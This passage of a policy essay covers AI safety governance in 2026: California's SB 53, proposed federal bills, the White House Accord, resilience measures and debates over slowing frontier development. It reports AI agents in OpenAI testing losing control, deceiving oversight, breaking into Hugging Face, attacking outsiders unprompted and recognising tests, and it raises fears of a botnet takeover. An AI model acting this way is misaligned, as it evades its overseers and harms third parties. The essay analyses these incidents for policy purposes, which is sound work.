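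*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while giving the state the means to check them. It adds that similar frameworks have followed in New York and Illinois. The report is not an independent assessment, because Scott Singer, one of its lead figures, also helped to lead the 2025 Californian review that proposed the approach. It does acknowledge unsettled questions, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should separate the incident reports that matter from those that don't.

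### Incidents that nobody has to report

For an uncertain risk, the most useful reports are about near misses, because the harm hasn't happened yet. Current laws are weakest on near misses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft federal bill from June 2026. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, while the federal draft had no such requirement. However, the state laws do include models that use deception to get around their developer's controls or monitoring, which the federal draft left out.

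It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the agents were hacking in a test meant to make them hack.

The law's definition of a reportable incident mattered more than its 15-day deadline. OpenAI published its account the day after its staff worked out what had happened, well before the deadline. California would have benefited more from hearing about the earlier warnings, which had hurt nobody. If the law had required a report within two days of any loss of control, harmful or not, officials could have known more than a month before the attack. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise the first warning as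 a loss of control.

California's government now wants to make this change. The recommendations it announced in November include wider incident reporting, state-set safety standards, and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and most deadlines would fall from 15 days to two. Companies would also disclose each quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI that does AI research. They would have to give licensed evaluators full access and prove that they had complied.

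None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a law it passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. A law could take effect sooner if two-thirds of each house votes for it, or if the new governor, Xavier Becerra, calls a special session.

A badly written definition can also make a new law ineffective. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But an incident is covered only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system that the company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

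### What the rules have revealed so far

After almost a year of SB 53, it is hard to point to anything important that the public learned because of it. Much of what is known about test awareness and misbehaviour comes from developers' detailed reports on their new models, but the leading companies published similar reports before the law required them. The law's marginal effect may be to keep them from stopping, which nobody can observe.

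The confidential reports may have been more useful. The California Legislature understandably exempted incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from the state's public records law, since they could contain trade secrets or help an attacker. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Starting in 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports the office has received or whether anyone has acted on them.

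On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office during an investigation that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times in testing. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Still, the breach looks very different as one of more than 80 failures of the same broad kind than it does as a single event.

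Bonta's claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, general areas of law much older than SB 53. He also complained that the full extent of the problem was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". He would have had less reason to complain if SB 53 had already been giving the state what it needed. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major laboratory has. That reply is a reason for a common reporting duty, because the public knows much more about OpenAI's failures than about those of companies that have not been through a lawsuit.

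Lawsuits can also make companies less willing to write things down. A law meant to encourage honest reports of near misses has to protect the people who send them, at least from having a report they sent promptly used as the main evidence against them. SB 53's confidentiality helps somewhat, but it does not stop the state from suing.

### Audits and the White House Accord

Unlike testers, who examine what a model does, auditors examine whether a company's controls work as it claims. In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate AI auditors. One of its two new laws requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. The other law creates a voluntary state credential for verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation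 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires companies to be audited, although an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered his agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

The federal government chose promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's name for all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

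- technical controls that monitor what models can do and whether they break into systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duty, but it now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

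Nearly all of this would take effect before harm occurs. How much it achieves depends on the auditors, and each company will choose and pay its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six audits could examine six different things. Whether any auditor publishes an unfavourable finding will be a better test than whether companies meet the December deadline. There may also be too few auditors. Wiblin says California's plan alone needs more qualified evaluators than exist. Separately, Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to recommend improvements in how companies report breaches to the federal government.

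An international version is weaker still. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", which would happen before harm, and shared alerts about serious incidents, which would mostly come after it. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help countries spot patterns that none of them would see alone.

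### Three bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed three broad laws on frontier AI, and none had passed by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

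| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a government licence | By suspending or restricting development if catastrophe is imminent | Mostly before, with incident reports after |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing approval, without which a company may not release a model | Before |
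| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a release, or by emergency order | Before, with liability after |

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the least prescriptive. It would require companies to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Unlike California's penalty, this one would grow the longer a company delayed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could intervene only when a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Someone would have to recognise the danger in time, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been active for days before anyone at OpenAI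 understood what was happening. The original bill would have replaced many state rules. Trahan's November revision would keep the stronger ones, but Obernolte has not signed on to it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by making approval a condition of release. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as medicine licensing does. The Act's main limitation is timing, since approval before release would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, which involved a research model that had not been released.

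Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft soon afterwards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, a Republican, says that companies should show "they've done their homework" before systems go into wide use. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally, a stage that the MONITOR Act does not cover. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability applies after harm, but it gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand, including about dangers that no regulator has thought of. It is less effective against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

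Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but think its biggest problem is time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. At the UN panel's rates, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about 6- to 23-fold in that time. Regulators would need to write thresholds they can revise without going back to Congress.

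The bills may not pass, because Trump opposes binding rules and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin doubts that strong rules could get that many votes soon, but he sees signs of very large majorities for protecting whistleblowers and making incident reports compulsory. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. So rules that produce evidence are likely to reach federal law before rules for acting on it, unless an incident worse than the one in July changes the votes.

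## Resilience and limits on development

A government without a reliable probability of harm can still act early in two broad ways. It can build resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm, or it can limit frontier development by slowing or restricting the most capable AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Limits mainly reduce the threat, while resilience reduces vulnerability and consequences. The FAS recommends some of both, but many people in the debate think one or the other can't work.

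### Reducing harm without knowing the odds

Suppose an attack on hospitals' computers would cause $20 billion of damage, and reliable backups would halve it. The backups would save $10 billion if the attack happened, whether its chance was 1% a year or 20%. A government can therefore compare two ways of protecting hospitals, or run an exercise to check that the backups work, without knowing how likely an attack is. It still needs a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to spend. Backups that cost $200 million a year pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 2%.

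Some measures are worthwhile whatever the chance of AI misuse, because they also protect against disasters with a known base rate. The world has had at least five respiratory pandemics since 1918, or roughly one every 20 years: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19. A programme that cost $2 billion a year and prevented $100 billion of damage in each pandemic would prevent about $5 billion of damage a year on average, even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen.

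*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026), by three researchers supported by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, recommends a similar shift of emphasis. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide advises governments not to focus only on predicting probabilities and impacts. They could also reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and stay able to adapt as knowledge changes. For example, a hospital that installs security fixes promptly is less vulnerable. Keeping medical devices on a separate network stops a break-in at the billing office from reaching them, and staff who have practised working on paper can cope with an attack that nobody predicted.

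The guide draws on other fields, where regulators and companies have had decades to develop such approaches. AI developers have adopted one of them, defence in depth, which means placing several independent safeguards between a danger and the harm. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a single stolen password that opens all three would bring the chance of failure much closer to one in ten.

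*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) goes further, making resilience the central goal of AI policy and drawing on engineering, psychology and ecology. Engineers usually want a damaged system to work as it did before, while ecologists also want to know whether a burned forest will grow back or permanently become grassland. Both concerns apply to AI. After a cyberattack, a hospital can restore its files from the night before, but it can't return to a time when few criminals could find software flaws, so it has to change how it works. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring resilience to advanced AI, distinguishes three such abilities. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to respond, absorb and recover. Adaptive capacity is the ability to plan for future challenges, and transformative capacity is the ability to change institutions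 fundamentally.

RAND contrasts resilience with the do-nothing approach to social media and the wait-and-see approach to AI, both of which it says have failed to strengthen institutions. This is a reasonable criticism of neglect, but not evidence that a resilience strategy would have done better.

### Measures against cyberattacks and epidemics

Many of the measures are ordinary security and public health work.

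| Aim | Against cyberattacks | Against epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce vulnerability | Install fixes quickly, use AI to find flaws before attackers do | Screen orders for synthetic genetic material, improve ventilation |
| Limit the spread of harm | Separate networks, restrict what each password can open | Detect outbreaks early, stock protective equipment |
| Keep the ability to adapt | Keep backups and manual alternatives, and practise using them | Maintain the capacity to develop and make new vaccines quickly |

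Quick fixes have become more valuable because attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from the published repair, as the system that Google found in November 2026 did. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to do this by hand, and a company takes 30 days to install the repair. The company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. The company would then have to install repairs within 21 days to be as safe as before. Companies can measure these times, which makes this part of resilience easier to manage than most. But rushed repairs can also cause failures. According to the director of national intelligence, some US government systems failed to come back up properly after urgent repairs that November.

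The breach of Hugging Face is a rare test of real defences against AI agents. The company caught the attack itself and kept the damage modest, but it relied on specialists that many hospitals and water companies don't have.

The evidence for biology is mostly forecasts, though vaccines have a track record. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that, if AI could help many non-experts make a virus, better AI safeguards and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material would together cut the risk of a large epidemic by roughly two-thirds. The estimate doesn't show how much screening would help by itself. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, helped by more than $10 billion from the US government. That was extremely fast by historical standards, but millions of people died before they could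 get a vaccine.

Evidence on what works is otherwise thin. Bengio and colleagues found that many measures for resilience to AI were at an early stage or had not been systematically evaluated. For *AI Risk Mitigations*, researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative screened over 12,000 records and collected 2,206 proposed safeguards from 47 documents, but they warn that the collection does not show which safeguards organisations use or how effective they are. They also left out documents about a single sector or a single risk, so a plan that dealt only with epidemics would not appear.

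### Where resilience falls short

Resilience helps least against irreversible losses. A hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack, but it cannot bring back someone who died during the attack. After a loss of control in the strict sense, recovery may be impossible. Preparation could still help earlier. For example, escaped AI agents would have less to seize if a power company could run its grid without an internet connection.

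Defences also take time to build. Suppose a health service needs three years to replace its outdated computers. At the rates the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow between 35-fold and 512-fold in that time. Danger doesn't grow in proportion to task length, but a plan based on attackers' abilities in the first year could be badly out of date by the third.

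Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks, so they have limited reason to pay for society's defences. The known investments in resilience were small compared with private investment in generative AI, which reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience, acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. They say this is because the federal government is sluggish and because intervening in AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large. Officials also get little credit for preventing disasters.

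This weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. A policy that would work if governments funded it well may be worse than a cruder one that they would actually carry out. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments that neglect resilience will eventually have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. That may be right, but the warning doesn't make governments more likely to fund resilience.

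Planning for resilience still involves uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues note that targeted measures are difficult to design without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious. Backups help against almost any attack, but a stockpile of one vaccine helps only if the attacker picks that disease, so the government still has to estimate how likely different attacks are.

### The case for slowing down

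Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies have to slow the rate at which models improve so that safety work can keep up. He was convinced by September because progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and because a large group of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them in the breach of Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

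His forecast assumes that misalignment stays about the same while capability grows, but the evidence on that is mixed. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) says that newer models often do better on safety benchmarks, and that the recent incidents came mostly from flaws in oversight and engineering that companies know how to fix. But models increasingly recognise tests, which makes good scores less reassuring, and some agents attacked outsiders even when they could have solved their task properly.

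Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when activists first called for one, because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of that period's models to trying to learn human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No one has measured how much a year of research improves safety, so this is a judgement, but he makes it as someone who sees the research.

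Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. In his November follow-up, he added that the law should set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

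Amodei's essay quickly gained support from people who stood to lose by it. According to Common Dreams, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. In July, before Amodei wrote the essay, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

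Others want development to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently forbid AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities and immediately pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could face forced closure, and individual developers up to 20 years in prison. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly warned of a race in which even worried developers fear slowing down, because rival companies or countries would go on without them. If he is right, voluntary restraint will fail but a law that stops everyone at once might work, which explains why some people want a legal ban.

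Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. He would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Zvi, who thinks Amodei's plan is too weak, replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. Zvi also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about rivals and how much about benefits.

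### Whether rivals would take the lead

The most common objection to slowing down AI development is that China would not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines this objection. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. The true gap may be about two months longer because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

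Chinese developers have kept up partly by copying methods that others have already proved and by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. IFP estimates that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes half of that gap. These are rough estimates from scarce evidence. American companies have begun to hide more of their models' reasoning, which makes copying harder, though not impossible.

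Slower American AI development could also slow Chinese development, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If American companies worked at half their usual pace for a year while Chinese companies kept to theirs, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters of their usual pace, the lead would still be four months. A complete American halt for a year would lose the lead in both cases. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause by one country than against moderate pacing.

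ChinaTalk also considers rules that only delay public releases. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between them might not change. But the delay wouldn't slow capability growth inside the companies, where the Hugging Face breach began.

A rival also has to want to slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a two-player race mathematically. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, how bad losing control would be and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both players would rather pause but fear that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. According to the article, the laggard stops sprinting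 when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The model is too simple to predict what Beijing will do, but it suggests that sharing evidence about incidents could matter as much as export controls, which get far more space in Amodei's essay. The White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China.

Neither government welcomed the proposal. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". He later told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported on 19 November, although he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the essay as an attempt to "exclude China from the global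 AI governance system".

Most American voters, by contrast, favor caution. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if this slows development. But people who want safety rules may not support a two-year slowdown or a ban, and a president who opposes binding rules can veto them.

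### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay holds back medicines that would save 100,000 lives, and the danger is an epidemic that would kill 1.4 million people. The delay saves more lives than are lost waiting for the medicines only if it cuts the chance of the epidemic by more than about seven percentage points, which is a lot to expect. If the danger is human extinction, cutting its probability by about 1 in 80,000 is enough, even counting only people alive today. However, nobody can show that a policy reduces a risk by so little. People who worry about different disasters can therefore agree about the medicines but disagree about the delay.

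Limits could also protect the companies already in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that limits would burden new companies, which can't afford the same compliance costs. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, and that METR received some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason for an independent body to choose and pay the evaluators, though they don't show that any evaluation was wrong. If leading companies were allowed to agree on how fast to develop AI, the agreement would look much like a cartel unless a government supervised it.

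Even rules aimed only at the frontier could discourage a newcomer from trying to reach it. But an unrestricted race can also concentrate power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names two major risks from AI, loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about state power. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. They don't rule out such measures, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want. They argue that to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict the publication of model weights and perhaps control access to models over the internet. It would need more power as capabilities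 grew, and it would have to impose similar controls on the next powerful technology.

This is a strong argument against open-ended authority, and anyone who proposes limits should be able to say where they would stop. It is weaker against a narrow law with an expiry date. The Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, would impose a permanent ban. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, the bill is extraordinary because it would act before harm occurs and restrict companies that have caused none. But it wouldn't bypass the democratic process, since Congress would have to pass it.

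### Checking that developers have slowed down

An agreement to slow AI development would do little if nobody could detect violations. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear arms control. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. Amodei accepts that companies may be able to get around limits on inputs such as computing power.

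Narayanan and Kapoor add that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, and that stopping their spread still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are widely known and adversaries can match the frontier within months. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can indeed copy them, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far if they mean that developers face no physical constraint. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the gap in computing power is the main reason to expect a large American lead. Governments can count large data centres and find out who supplies their chips.

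Evaluators inside companies could see much more than a satellite. They could check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims, so Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Zvi reports that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Those companies volunteered, and an evaluator in a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese evaluator in an American one, would meet far more resistance. IFP recommends that the United States and China use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would be worth doing even if neither plans to slow down, because verification methods take time to develop.

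### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety, but much of it depends on three questions of fact.

| Question | Answer that favours resilience | Answer that favours limits | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast do capabilities spread? | Within months, whatever governments do | Slowly enough for limits to buy useful time | Chinese models trail by about seven months, partly by learning from American ones |
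| Who gains more from AI? | Defenders | Attackers | Mixed for cyberattacks, little direct evidence for biology |
| Can society recover from the worst harm? | Yes, at a cost | No | No recorded AI harm on the scale in dispute |

How quickly AI capabilities spread depends partly on policy. If rivals would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models to learn from, then how American companies release and protect their models affects how long a limit would last. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a lead of a few months as a reason to put resilience first, but someone who wants limits could cite the same figures as a reason to protect the lead and use it.

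The balance between attack and defence differs by field. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws, and defenders can then repair those flaws everywhere, although many organisations are slow to do so. If a new pathogen were released, a defender with equally good AI would still need months to test and manufacture a vaccine, and the pathogen would spread in the meantime. FAS recommends speeding up defensive uses of AI while keeping the most dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available, which makes sense if governments can change the balance.

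Whether to build resilience or limit development is the hardest question, because the worst harms have not happened, and the answer depends on the danger. Society recovers from thefts of money and data, and the ability to commit them has already spread, so resilience is the better investment against them. There is a stronger case for limiting AI's ability to help create a new pathogen, alongside building defences that would also work against natural outbreaks. Loss of control could start inside a leading laboratory before anyone else has a comparable model, so limits on a handful of companies could be useful even if their capabilities would reach everyone within a year.

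The two policies can also work together, because limits on development can give people time to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders longer to prepare. If a developer found that its new model could break into the software that runs water systems, a six-month delay would do almost no good unless engineers used it to repair that software.

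The FAS suggests that policymakers ask advocates of any measure what evidence would change their minds, and whether they expect it to arrive in time. A good answer from an advocate of slowing down would name a result that would end the slowdown. Someone who relies on resilience could name proof that hospitals and power companies still take weeks to install software patches that AI can turn into an attack within a day.
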